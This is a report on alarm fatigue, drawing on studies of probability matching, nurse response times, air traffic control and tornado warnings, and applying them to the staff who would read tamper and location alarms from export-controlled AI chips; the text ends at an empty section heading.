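# Alarm fatigue among inspectors and security operations staff, and what it means for AI chip safeguards

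## What alarm fatigue is and who would watch over AI chips

Alarm fatigue is a decline in people's response to alarms after many that needed no action. The term is most familiar from hospitals, where bedside monitors sound far more often than patients need help, but the pattern occurs wherever people watch for uncommon events through imperfect sensors, including at chemical plants, computer security desks, and the fences of nuclear sites. The word "fatigue" is slightly misleading, because even a well-rested guard may ignore an alarm at the start of a shift if foxes set off all of last month's alarms.

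Safeguards on AI chips could soon produce similar alarms. The United States is close to passing a law that would require exported AI chips to have some way of showing their location, and somebody would then have to read the signals and visit the sites. No inspectorate for these chips has a track record, so any claim about how the staff of one would behave has to be inferred from other fields.

### Three causes under one name

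Alarms can lose credibility as people learn how often they turn out to be real and adjust their responses. Someone who has found nothing behind nineteen alarms out of twenty will respond to the next one slowly, only glance at it, or ignore it. Some people drift into probability matching, which means responding to about the same share of alarms as they believe to be real. This is sensible up to a point, since every response takes time. But a real alarm usually looks like a false one, so a person who skips half the alarms can expect to miss about half the real events.

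Staff can be overloaded even when they trust every alarm. If 200 alarms arrive in a shift and each takes ten minutes to check, the work would take more than 33 hours, so one person would leave most of them unopened. Delays start to build well before staff are fully busy, because alarms arrive in bursts.

People miss a larger share of the targets they are searching for when those targets are rare, whether or not an alarm has sounded. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. An inspector who has looked at hundreds of intact seals, for example, becomes more likely to overlook a broken one. Calling this "alarm fatigue" stretches the term, but the outcome is the same, because a person fails to act on a real event in front of them. Inspectors of AI chips would face this effect on every routine visit.

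These causes call for different remedies. Extra staff will clear a queue but won't make the alarms more believable. A sensor with fewer false alarms helps with both trust and workload, but does little for an inspector who finds everything in order on every routine visit. The causes can also make one another worse. For example, someone who closes alarms unopened for lack of time never sees the real ones, and so grows more confident that there are none.

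### What the safeguards are

In this report, a "governed" AI chip is one with safeguards that report its location, use or physical integrity to an outside party. The immediate reason for governing chips is that advanced AI chips are being smuggled into China despite US export controls that restrict their sale there. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* relays Bloomberg's reporting that operators in western China were building data centers with room for 115,000 restricted processors from NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips. According to the same reporting, US officials believe at least that many have already entered China.

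The best-developed safeguard is a location check based on delay. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, and the chip returns a signed reply. Because nothing travels faster than light, a smuggler can't make a distant chip seem close by speeding up its reply. If the signing key has stayed inside the chip, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than about 1,500 kilometers away (about 1,000 if the signal runs through optical fiber, where light is slower). A slow reply proves very little, since a busy network can cause the same delay as distance, so the check can easily raise false alarms.

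Integrity checks look at the chip's software. NVIDIA offers them through Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for data-center chips. According to NVIDIA's post introducing the service, a small program on the server collects measurements from the graphics processing unit (GPU, the usual type of AI chip), and the GPU signs them with a certificate stored on the device. A remote NVIDIA service compares the measurements with reference values and returns a pass or a fail. The checks run daily or on demand. They work only on the two newest chip families, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Owners of the older Hopper chips get the monitoring without the integrity check.

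Usage reports would show an outside party how hard a chip is working, which might reveal a large undeclared computing job. Fleet Intelligence already collects this kind of data, including utilization, power draw and temperature, but its purpose is to help owners run their machines efficiently.

Tamper sensors and seals protect the hardware. A tamper sensor alerts staff at screens when someone opens or drills into an enclosure. A seal sends no signal when it breaks, so someone has to travel to the site to check it. NVIDIA lists neither among the features of Fleet Intelligence. The last safeguard is the site visit, in which someone counts the chips and examines them along with the paperwork.

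### What exists and what the law requires

As of early December 2026, no US statute requires any of this, but chip sellers have begun to require some of it by contract. Initially, customers could choose whether to install Fleet Intelligence, software that would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with NVIDIA's own servers, according to an NVIDIA official in TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. By early November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enroll to get official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which cites Bloomberg. Elsewhere enrollment was still voluntary, and NVIDIA did not automatically receive location data from every user.

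NVIDIA went further on November 30, saying in a press release that it would require the service for "neoclouds" outside the United States, meaning newer companies that rent out AI computing. It said the service already covered over 100,000 GPUs and that its own checks at customer sites would continue. The stated purpose is to let customers verify the identity and location of their products when they are audited by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. That is not a live feed to a government office, so the first person to see a failed check probably works for the chip's owner, who may be the culprit in a smuggling case.

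The Chip Security Act would legally require such checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers circulated revised wording in November so they could attach it to the annual defense bill. The last senator whose consent was needed gave it on December 3, according to unnamed sources cited by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so enactment looks likely, but the vote is still to come and the final wording could differ from earlier drafts.

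A fair example of those drafts is Representative Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The term covers on-site audits, periodic statements by trusted companies that all their chips are accounted for, location checks based on delay, and physical security mechanisms, which could include seals. The draft does not direct the department to require a kill switch, or any location check that would need physical changes to the hardware. It calls for a separate study of ways to prevent tampering, due within two years and then annually for three more. A first rule along these lines would probably rely on software and visits, with tamper-sensing enclosures coming later, if at all.

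The reporting clause in Huizenga's text is the most relevant to alarm fatigue. Under it, the final rule may require companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination, including cases with evidence of tampering. This trigger is much broader than evidence of theft, since even a broken network link would meet it. The draft gives companies a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism before they must report, and the length of that grace period could affect how many alarms reach the government more than any sensor does.

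It is unclear who would read the alarms. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the added work for BIS would take the equivalent of 10 full-time employees and cost $12 million through 2031. The tasks it lists are writing regulations, processing license applications, finding unlicensed exporters and preparing reports to Congress. It does not list reading alarms or inspecting sites.

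### The alarm reader and the field inspector

Two kinds of staff would watch over AI chips. Alarm readers would monitor incoming alarms remotely and decide which to pursue, while field inspectors would visit sites to examine chips, seals and records. Nobody has published a log of either job for governed chips, so the daily work has to be inferred from what existing tools report and what smugglers have allegedly done.

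The person reading the alerts might start the morning with the results of the overnight integrity checks. Most chips have passed. Some have failed, most likely because their configuration is out of date. NVIDIA's check covers this as well as tampering, so a site that is late with an update could produce many failures at once. Other chips have stopped responding, and at first a chip that has died looks the same as one that someone has removed and driven across a border. A few chips have replied too slowly to confirm their location. If the person shares a console with the data center's operators, these results appear among alerts about heat, power and memory errors.

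A tamper alarm signals that someone may have interfered with a governed chip, its enclosure or its seal. Each alarm needs triage, a quick first check to decide whether to close it or pursue it. The person reading the alarm looks at the maintenance calendar and the chip's history, and may phone the site. Nearly every alarm ends there, and the rest may go to a field inspector.

An inspector sees far fewer alarms and far more ordinary equipment. They walk along rows of near-identical servers, compare serial numbers with a list, look at seals and read repair records, and on almost every visit everything will match. The serial numbers may match even when the servers are fake. Engadget describes a case in which a company in Bangkok bought about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers that allegedly went straight to China. To deceive compliance officers, the conspirators are said to have loosened the serial-number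 stickers on genuine machines with a hair dryer and moved them to dummies. An inspector who compared stickers with a list would have passed those dummies. An on-site integrity check would have caught them, because a dummy has no chip to sign a reply. Checking the electricity supply might have caught them too. Officials say the buyer lacked the 100 megawatts of data-center capacity that so many servers would need, though NVIDIA disputes that this was a warning sign.

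The reader is therefore more exposed to overload and lost credibility, while the inspector is more exposed to rarity. But an inspector whom readers keep sending out on false alarms will lose faith in the alarms too.

### How to measure an alarm

The hit rate is the share of real events that set off the sensor's alarm. A false alarm is any alarm that sounds when the event it is meant to detect has not happened. A nuisance alarm is a false alarm with a known harmless cause, such as an animal at a fence or scheduled maintenance. Guard forces often reserve "false alarm" for alarms whose cause nobody could establish, and count nuisance alarms separately. Here "false alarm" covers both, because both take up staff time and make staff more likely to doubt the next alarm.

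Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that are real. It is easy to confuse with the hit rate. The hit rate starts from the real events and counts how many set off an alarm, while PPV starts from the alarms and counts how many had a real event behind them. A manufacturer can measure a hit rate on a test bench. What the alarm reader experiences is the PPV, which depends on how common tampering is:

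PPV = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

In this formula, p is the share of checks with tampering, H is the hit rate, and F is the chance of an alarm on an untampered chip. The numerator is the share of all checks that produce a true alarm. The denominator adds the share that produce a false one.

Suppose 10 out of 1,000 chips have been tampered with, and an alarm goes off for 90% of the tampered chips and 10% of the untampered ones.

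| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Untampered | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

The sensor catches 9 out of 10 tampered chips, but only 9 of its 108 alarms are real, so the PPV (the share of alarms that are real) is one in twelve. Catching all 10 would barely help, because only 10 of 109 alarms would then be real. Cutting the false alarm rate, F, from 10% to 1% would leave about 10 false alarms beside the 9 real ones and raise the PPV to nearly one half. If tampering were ten times rarer and F stayed at 10%, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

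Most alarms are real only if pH is larger than (1 − p)F. When tampering is rare, this roughly means that F has to be smaller than p. If one check in 10,000 involves real tampering, the sensor must go off on fewer than about one in 10,000 untampered chips. That is very hard to achieve for a sensor that depends on network delays and punctual software updates. Nobody knows p for governed chips, and the smuggling estimates do not provide it, because most chips smuggled into unregistered data centers are not among those being checked.

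F also applies separately to each check. With daily checks on 100,000 GPUs, about the number Fleet Intelligence covers now, an F of one in 1,000 would produce about 100 false alarms a day. The number of governed chips could grow well beyond that. According to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese buyers alone by May 2026, although none had shipped by then. Daily checks on that many chips would produce almost 900 false alarms a day at the same F.

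## How false alarms change the response to the next alarm

People learn how often an alarm is real by investigating what set it off, and each result shifts their estimate. Suppose someone new to reviewing tamper alarms expects half of them to be real, but holds this view only as firmly as if they had seen one real alarm and one false one. If they keep a running tally that includes those two, their estimate would fall to 1 in 12 after ten false alarms in a row, and to 1 in 52 after fifty.

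People can keep quite an accurate count of an alarm's errors if they find out whether each of their decisions was right. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) gave students 100 practice trials with an unreliable alarm and sounded a buzzer after every wrong decision. The students' estimates of the number of false alarms and missed events were usually close to the true numbers. People who read alarms from governed chips would probably get worse feedback. A smuggler can blame a real tamper alarm on a late software update, and a reader who believes this will count the alarm as false. A reader who skips alarms may also keep distrusting a sensor long after somebody has fixed it.

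When false alarms make people respond less to later alarms, psychologists call it the cry-wolf effect, after Aesop's fable. Breznitz's *Cry Wolf* (1984) brought the fable into research on warning systems. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, he threatened people in laboratory experiments with painful shocks and then canceled them, and every false alarm made the warnings seem less trustworthy.

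### How many alarms people answer

The best-known measurement of how false alarms affect later responses is Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*. They gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task that required thought and coordination, and interrupted it with alarms of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true. The other 10% or so answered nearly all of the alarms or nearly none. The alarms also varied in urgency, from a green light with a mild sound to a red light with an insistent one. Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect*, the dissertation the paper is based on, found that urgency and the difficulty of the main task had only modest effects on response rates.

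Matching wastes effort when real and false alarms look alike. If 25 of 100 alarms are real, someone who matches that rate by answering 25 at random will catch about six real ones and waste about 19 checks. They will also correctly ignore about 56 false alarms, which brings their right decisions to about 62, compared with 75 for someone who ignored every alarm.

Ignoring every alarm is a bad policy if a missed event does serious harm. Someone who weighs the costs should answer an alarm when its PPV exceeds the cost of a check divided by the cost of missing a real event. If missing a server theft costs 100 times as much as a check, they should answer every alarm if more than one in 100 is real, and none if fewer are. The same calculation applies to all alarms that look alike, so a person who answers only some of them is either wasting checks or missing events worth catching.

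Manzey and colleagues looked at individuals instead of averages and found that some people do behave in this all-or-none way. Their first experiment put 56 students in a simulated control room of a chemical plant, where a red light marked containers of product as faulty. The students had to decide whether to send each container for rework while also doing sums to order chemicals, and they could not check whether the light was right. The sensor had the same hit rate (80%) and false alarm rate (40%) in every group. Only the share of faulty containers differed, which moved the PPV from 10% in one group to 90% in another.

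On average, the students seemed to match their response rate to the PPV. By the second half of the experiment, they answered about 16% of alarms when the PPV was 10%, and almost all of them when it was 70% or more. But individual students varied widely. Of the 35 whose alarms had a PPV of 50% or lower, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered practically all of them. The middle group tended to answer more often than strict matching predicts. At a PPV of 50%, for example, they answered 66% of alarms.

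Supervisors can't tell from a team's average response rate whether every reader is still checking alarms. If a team answers half its alarms, each person might be answering half, or someone might have almost stopped looking. If each reader has their own list of sites, the sites on that person's list have hardly any protection. The experiment also suggests that trust in a sensor may depend on where it is installed. Staff who trust a sensor at a smuggling hub could reasonably stop trusting the identical device at sites where nobody tampers with anything.

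People who still respond to alarms may respond more slowly. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, had participants follow a target on a screen and paid them both for accurate tracking and for quick responses to warnings. Response times were short when the PPV was high, mostly long when it was low, and split into a fast cluster and a slow one in between. Manzey and colleagues report that quick responses predominated in Getty's data at a PPV of 39% and above, and slow ones at 25%. Getty and colleagues judged these strategies to be close to optimal for the payments on offer, so the participants weren't being careless. They had worked out that most warnings could wait, which is sensible unless a delay in responding to a real warning gives someone time to take a chip away.

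People sometimes silence the alarm altogether. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, 2026) cites the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where a blowout killed 11 workers in 2010. Someone had switched off the general safety alarm so that false alarms would not wake people at 3 a.m., which may have raised the death toll.

### Compliance and reliance

An alarm system also affects what people do while it is quiet. Researchers use "compliance" for acting when an alarm sounds and "reliance" for relaxing when it is silent. Someone who closes tamper alarms without opening them shows low compliance, while a field inspector who doesn't check the seals at a site because no alarm has come from there shows high reliance.

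Meyer, the psychologist who distinguished compliance from reliance, expected false alarms mainly to reduce compliance and missed events mainly to reduce reliance. The idea came from an experiment reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*. Participants adjusted only partly to how informative the warnings were, and they kept responding to uninformative ones until the end of the experiment.

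In an online experiment by Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, described in Nautilus, participants could spend points on protection against extreme weather over ten simulated seasons. Those whose forecasts were prone to false alarms spent less on protection than people with more accurate forecasts. Those whose forecasts were prone to miss extreme seasons spent more, whether or not there was a warning, because they no longer trusted a forecast of safety.

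Manzey and colleagues saw a similar separation in their simulated chemical plant, where a green light marked containers that the sensor had passed. In three of the groups, the green light was right at least 86% of the time. Every student in those groups left nearly all the green-lit containers alone, even though at least half of their red lights were false and many students had begun to ignore red lights. Reliance on the green light broke down badly only in the group where it was wrong more often than right. Two students in that group treated almost every green light as an alarm.

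Other researchers have found that false alarms reduce reliance as well. The new experiment by Ugarov and colleagues adds to this evidence. They told 207 subjects the chance of a $20 loss, gave them a warning or an all-clear from a source with known error rates, and let them pay $5 for protection. When the source never erred, only 4.9% of subjects bought protection after an all-clear. When the source sometimes raised false alarms but never missed an event, an all-clear still meant there was no risk, yet 28% bought protection after one. The subjects had apparently noticed that the source made mistakes but hadn't worked out which kind.

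For AI chips, misplaced reliance on a sensor when it raises no alarm may be harder to notice. If one check in 1,000 involves tampering, a sensor that misses half of all tampering will still be right about 99.95% of the time when it raises no alarm. Staff would have almost no chance of learning from experience how much it misses, and the laboratory results suggest that they would relax.

### What matching does to detection

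A tamper alarm only helps if the sensor goes off and somebody then acts. If people can't tell real alarms from false ones, the share of tampering they catch is the hit rate multiplied by the response rate. Someone who matches strictly has a response rate equal to the PPV, so:

detection = H × PPV

This can reverse the usual ranking of sensors. Suppose one check in 1,000 involves tampering, and compare two sensors over a million checks. The first has a hit rate of 99% but also goes off on 5% of untampered chips. The second has a hit rate of only 80% but goes off on 0.1% of untampered chips.

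| | Sensitive sensor | Less sensitive sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Tampered chips checked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Real alarms | 990 | 800 |
| False alarms | 49,950 | 999 |
| PPV | 1.9% | 44% |
| Alarms answered under strict matching | 990 | 800 |
| Tampered chips caught | 19 | 356 |
| Detection | 1.9% | 36% |

The sensitive sensor raises an alarm for nearly every tampered chip, but people who match their response rate to the share of alarms that are real will still miss about 98% of those chips. They do a similar amount of work with either sensor, because strict matching always leads them to answer as many alarms as there are real ones. With the sensitive sensor, however, they spread those answers at random over about 51,000 alarms, compared with about 1,800 for the other sensor.

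If staff answered every alarm, the sensitive sensor would again catch more tampered chips than the other one, 990 compared with 800. But staff would have to answer about 49,000 more alarms to catch the extra 190, or roughly 260 alarms for each additional chip. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much a missed chip matters and how long a check takes. It is possible only if there are enough staff and they keep answering every alarm.

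Assuming strict matching is probably too pessimistic, because the students who matched loosely tended to answer too many alarms. Nobody in these experiments faced a PPV as low as 1.9%, so the response rate at that level is unknown. If readers answered 16% of the sensitive sensor's alarms, as the students did at a PPV of 10%, they would catch about 16% of the tampering. That is still less than half of what strict matchers would catch with the other sensor.

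People who design hospital alarms worry about the same arithmetic. A monitor raises an alarm when a patient's systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) falls below a set threshold. A higher threshold catches more patients who are in trouble, but also many more who are fine. One theoretical model assumes that clinicians match their response rate to the share of alarms that are real. At a threshold of 90 mm Hg, they would respond to only 8.6% of alarms. The best threshold in the model is 77 mm Hg, where fewer patients set off the alarm but clinicians respond to a larger share of alarms.

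The model also covers a tiered alarm, which tells clinicians how far the blood pressure has strayed. When clinicians have time for only some of the alarms, this improves their chances of rescuing patients, because they no longer have to choose at random. H × PPV gives the chance of rescue only while alarms look alike, and any information that separates likely emergencies from unlikely ones will raise that chance. These figures are calculated, though, and field studies are needed to show whether nurses really match their response rate to the PPV.

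### When people keep responding

In the chemical-plant experiment, the students had no information except the light. Later experiments in the same series let students check the alarms. Manzey and colleagues gave 80 new students a menu from which they could open a heat image of the container, which always showed whether the product was faulty. Each check took about eight seconds and kept them from their other task. Being able to check nearly eliminated the cry-wolf effect. Even when 90% of alarms were false, checking was the most common response, no student ignored more than 90% of the alarms, and the students made the right decision on 98% of them.

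Checking alarms reduced the number of chemical orders students completed. Those whose alarms had a PPV of 50% or lower averaged about 61 orders, compared with about 75 for similar groups who had been unable to check. Students still seemed willing to accept this loss, as they checked only slightly less when a third experiment raised the time for a check to about 14 seconds.

Extra work weakened the response to alarms more than slower checks did. In the fourth experiment, students had a third task to do at the same time, and the cry-wolf effect returned among those with a PPV of 10%. They ignored most of their alarms, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. At a PPV of 30%, checking was still the most common response. People seem to put up with a very poor alarm if they can check it quickly and have time to do so, but not if they are busy.

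People reading alarms from AI chips could check things like the maintenance calendar and the chip's history, but they would rarely have anything as good as the heat image, which was always right and took seconds to read. Often the next step would be to phone a site in another country and ask someone who might be involved in any theft. A reader who has made many such calls and heard the same harmless explanation each time may come to see the call as a waste of time.

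The best evidence that professionals can withstand false alarms comes from air traffic controllers, who receive a conflict alert when two aircraft may be about to get too close to each other. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined radar tracks around 495 such alerts in the United States and found that 45% were false, ranging from 28% to 58% between control centers. Controllers at centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that the unanswered alerts were the true ones, or that controllers responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert went off. The team reported a similar result for 497 alerts at five facilities in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, but this appears to be an earlier analysis of largely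 the same data, so it adds little independent support.

The controllers' early action probably explains the result. They were already watching the aircraft, so the alert was a second assessment of something they could see. A raw count of unanswered alerts is also a poor measure of alarm fatigue, because ignoring an alert is harmless if it goes away by itself or the controller has already dealt with the problem. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers in towers, approach control and en-route centers (which handle aircraft between airports) gave no response to most alerts, many of which were very brief.

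This may not fully apply to AI chips, for two reasons. First, someone reading chip alarms has no equivalent of the controllers' radar screen to show them the chip between alarms, so they can't act before an alarm and have little basis for judging that one is false. Second, the controllers' alerts were true far more often than tamper alarms are likely to be. Even at the worst center in the study, 42% of alerts were true, which is close to the PPV of the better sensor in the table above.

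Some alert systems are much worse. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 91% of low-altitude warnings and 62% of conflict alerts at en-route centers were nuisance alerts. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness*, experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts that a system in West Africa had produced over 11 months and classified 313 as false. Wickens and colleagues' findings don't show how controllers respond when fewer than one alert in a hundred is true, which is closer to what people reading alarms from AI chip safeguards might face.

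### Why studies of weather warnings disagree

Evidence from research on weather warnings is mixed. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, so if people responded to warnings only as often as they prove true, most would ignore a given warning. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared areas with different false alarm ratios and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms were more common. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas), expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries were 14% to 32% higher.

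Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from four surveys of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States. The actual false alarm ratio for tornado warnings in a person's county did not predict whether they took protective action. People overestimated the accuracy of warnings, and their beliefs about the false alarm ratio were unrelated to the actual ratio in their county. Those who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter.

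Casualty figures record real harm but don't show what people did when they heard the warning, and areas with many false alarms may be more dangerous for other reasons that the analysis missed. Surveys ask people directly, but people may claim to be more careful than they are. A controlled experiment avoids these problems but is less realistic. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes one in which participants decided whether to salt roads against overnight ice, some of them with advice from a computer aid. When 68% of the aid's recommendations to salt were false alarms (38 of 56) rather than 64% (29 of 45), participants trusted it less and followed its advice less often. The effect was moderate, but so was the difference in false alarms.

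The disagreement may come from how well people know the record of false alarms. Most residents hear a tornado warning only occasionally, and if the storm misses their street they may never find out whether it touched down elsewhere, so they can't match their response to the record. Participants in the ice experiment, like the students in the alarm laboratories, made many decisions in quick succession, and their behavior tracked the record more closely. If this explanation is right, the surveys of residents should offer little reassurance to anyone planning a chip inspectorate, because staff who handle alarms all day will know the record very well.

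When a false alarm is hard to miss, even the public may quickly learn to discount the next one. In Carnation, a small town in Washington State, the siren that warns of a dam failure went off by mistake eight times in four years. The first time, residents rushed to evacuate and blocked the roads. Nautilus reports that the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time the siren sounded, but nobody joined him. One resident said she would now wait to find out if an alarm was real. But the director of the town's senior center said the false alarms had left her organization better prepared.

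### How people value a warning before they live with it

In the experiment by Ugarov and colleagues, subjects knew the warnings' exact error rates but had not experienced a series of false alarms. After a warning from a source that could raise false alarms but never missed an event, 81% still paid for protection. These warnings were right about half the time on average, and protection was cheap compared with the loss, so a person who cared only about expected money would have bought it in about 88% of cases. The gap between the two figures was small enough to be due to chance. This suggests that a known false alarm rate does not by itself discourage people from responding, at least when warnings are right fairly often and a miss costs four times as much as a response.

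The same subjects were worse at judging what a warning system was worth. Ugarov and colleagues asked them how much they would pay for warnings of different quality, and compared their answers with what the warnings would save on average. When the event had a 10% or 20% chance of happening, subjects bid about $0.61 too much, out of a maximum of $5, for systems that produced false alarms but no misses. They did not fully account for how many false alarms such a system produces when the event is rare. Neither their attitudes to risk nor their skill with probabilities fully explained the mistake, and the best explanation was that they treated false alarms and misses as interchangeable.

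Tampering with AI chips is probably much rarer than the events in this experiment, so people would be even more likely to underestimate the harm false alarms do. An official or a cloud company choosing between the two sensors in the table might well prefer the one that catches 99% of tampering on the test bench, and the people who have to answer its 50,000 false alarms would have no part in that choice.

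## Nurses' responses to patient monitors

The best field measurements of alarm fatigue come from hospitals. Monitors log every alarm, cameras can record when the nurse comes in, and doctors can judge afterwards whether the patient needed attention. The nurses are also professionals caring for real patients, whereas wrong decisions in most of the laboratory experiments had only minor consequences.

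Hospital researchers often classify alarms by whether they are valid and whether they are actionable, rather than as true or false. An alarm is valid if it correctly reports the patient's condition, and actionable if the patient also needs a clinician to do something or consult a colleague. When a child's heart rate passes the limit during a crying fit, the alarm is valid but nonactionable. A failed integrity check on an AI chip is also valid but nonactionable if the chip only needs a software update. Fewer than 23% of alarms in intensive care are actionable, according to earlier research cited in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (2025).

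### Response times after many alarms

In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital to find out whether they responded more slowly after many nonactionable alarms. Half of the 40 sessions took place in intensive care, with children who needed a ventilator or drugs to support the heart, and half on a general ward. Up to six cameras in each room covered the monitor, the child, and the doors and windows nurses could look through. The team counted 5,070 alarms in 210 hours of video. Research assistants judged whether each alarm was valid and actionable, and a physician then checked their judgments.

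Among the 2,445 alarms about a patient's condition, 87.1% of those in intensive care and 99.0% of those on the ward were nonactionable. Sensor errors explain only part of this, since about 76% of the intensive care alarms were valid. Of the heart-rate alarms among them, 95% were valid but only 1% called for any action, so a more accurate sensor would have eliminated few of them.

The team measured response time from the start of an alarm until the nurse entered the room or looked in. They timed only potentially critical alarms, meaning those for a life-threatening heart rhythm or a vital sign outside its limits, and only when no clinician was already in the room. The median response time was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward. They were able to group 647 of the alarms by how many nonactionable alarms the same patient had set off in the preceding 120 minutes. In the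 table, the 90th percentile is the time by which nurses had answered 90% of the alarms, and the last column comes from a statistical model of all the response times.

| Unit | Nonactionable alarms in preceding 120 minutes | Alarms timed | Median (minutes) | 90th percentile (minutes) | Modeled response time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 | 18.6 | 2.8 |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 | 22.5 | 5.3 |
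| Intensive care | 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 | 32.0 | 8.5 |
| Ward | 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 | 25.0 | 7.7 |
| Ward | 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 | 44.6 | 11.5 |
| Ward | 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 | 63.8 | 15.6 |

In intensive care, the median response time rose tenfold between the lowest and highest bands, and the modeled time tripled. On the ward, the median barely changed and was shortest after 80 or more alarms, but the slowest responses became much slower. Nurses there answered 90% of alarms within 25 minutes in the lowest band and within almost 64 minutes in the highest, a change that a supervisor who watched only the median would have missed. In both units, the difference between the two highest bands could be due to chance, so it is unclear whether responses keep slowing beyond 80 alarms.

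A child who sets off 80 alarms in two hours is probably sicker or more restless than one who sets off ten, and the nurse may be busy preparing that child's treatment or looking after someone else. Bonafide and colleagues had too few nurses and patients to adjust for any of this. They also sought out nurses whose patients were already in the top quarter for alarms, and filmed only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. The nurses knew about the cameras, and four of the 36 said they had responded faster because of them. In an earlier study of adult orthopedic patients, which Bonafide and colleagues cite, Voepel-Lewis and colleagues similarly found that nurses took longer to answer low-oxygen alarms from the quarter of patients with the most alarms.

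### What a larger study changed

In 2017 Bonafide's team published a second study, large enough to separate some of these factors. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* summarizes the study, in which the team analyzed 551 hours of video of 100 patients and 38 nurses in one inpatient unit. According to HealthDay, the monitors raised 11,745 alarms, and only 50, about one in 235, were critical.

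Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) describes several of the factors that affected response times. The table gives the study's median response time for each group, adjusted for the other factors.

| Factor | Faster responses | Slower responses |
|---|---|---|
| Patients per nurse | One: 3.5 minutes | Two or more: 10.6 minutes |
| Nurse's experience | Under a year: 4.4 minutes | A year or more: 8.8 minutes |
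| Time into the shift | Second hour: 6.1 minutes | Eleventh hour: 14.1 minutes |
| Family at the bedside | Absent: 6.3 minutes | Present: 11.7 minutes |
| Type of patient | Complex care: 5.3 minutes | General pediatrics: 11.1 minutes |
| Earlier alarm that needed intervention | Yes: 5.5 minutes | No: 10.7 minutes |
| Type of alarm | Lethal heart rhythm: 1.2 minutes | Any other: 10.4 minutes |

Nurses with a single patient responded about three times as fast as the others, which suggests that workload affects response time. The slowdown over a shift looks like tiredness, but by the eleventh hour of a shift a nurse also knows her patients better and may have good reason to worry less. Experienced nurses may respond more slowly because they have lost trust in the alarms, or because they have become better at telling which ones can wait. The effect of an earlier intervention, which Bonafide and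 colleagues predicted in 2015, is easier to explain. A nurse who has had to treat a patient after one alarm has reason to think that the next alarm from that patient is real.

Recent exposure to nonactionable alarms did not predict response time in this study, according to Healio. The slower responses in 2015 may therefore have come from workload or differences between patients. The larger study is the better evidence for wards, but it did not cover intensive care, where the median had risen most steeply. It also does not rule out that nurses gradually lose trust in alarms over months, which would fit the gap between new and experienced nurses.

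Surveys have not settled whether more exposure means more fatigue. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025) surveyed 70 intensive care nurses in Germany and found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. A survey of that size could easily miss a modest difference. It also relies on self-reports, and nurses who have stopped hearing an alarm may not notice their own fatigue. Alarms may also tire staff in other ways. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026) cites research in which 75% to 79% of intensive care nurses had stress and sleep problems related to alarms.

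Nurses in the 2017 study responded much faster to actionable alarms, in less than a minute on average, and HealthDay reports that slow responses did not endanger any patient. In its summary, the hospital took this as a sign that nurses were very good at predicting which alarms would be important. Sowan and Reed were less comfortable with the results. In a commentary covered by Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*, they called the response times "astonishing." Fifty alarms are too few to establish how well nurses predict which alarms are important. Even if they had missed none of the 50, their true miss rate for important alarms could plausibly be as high as 6%.

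### Fatigue or judgment

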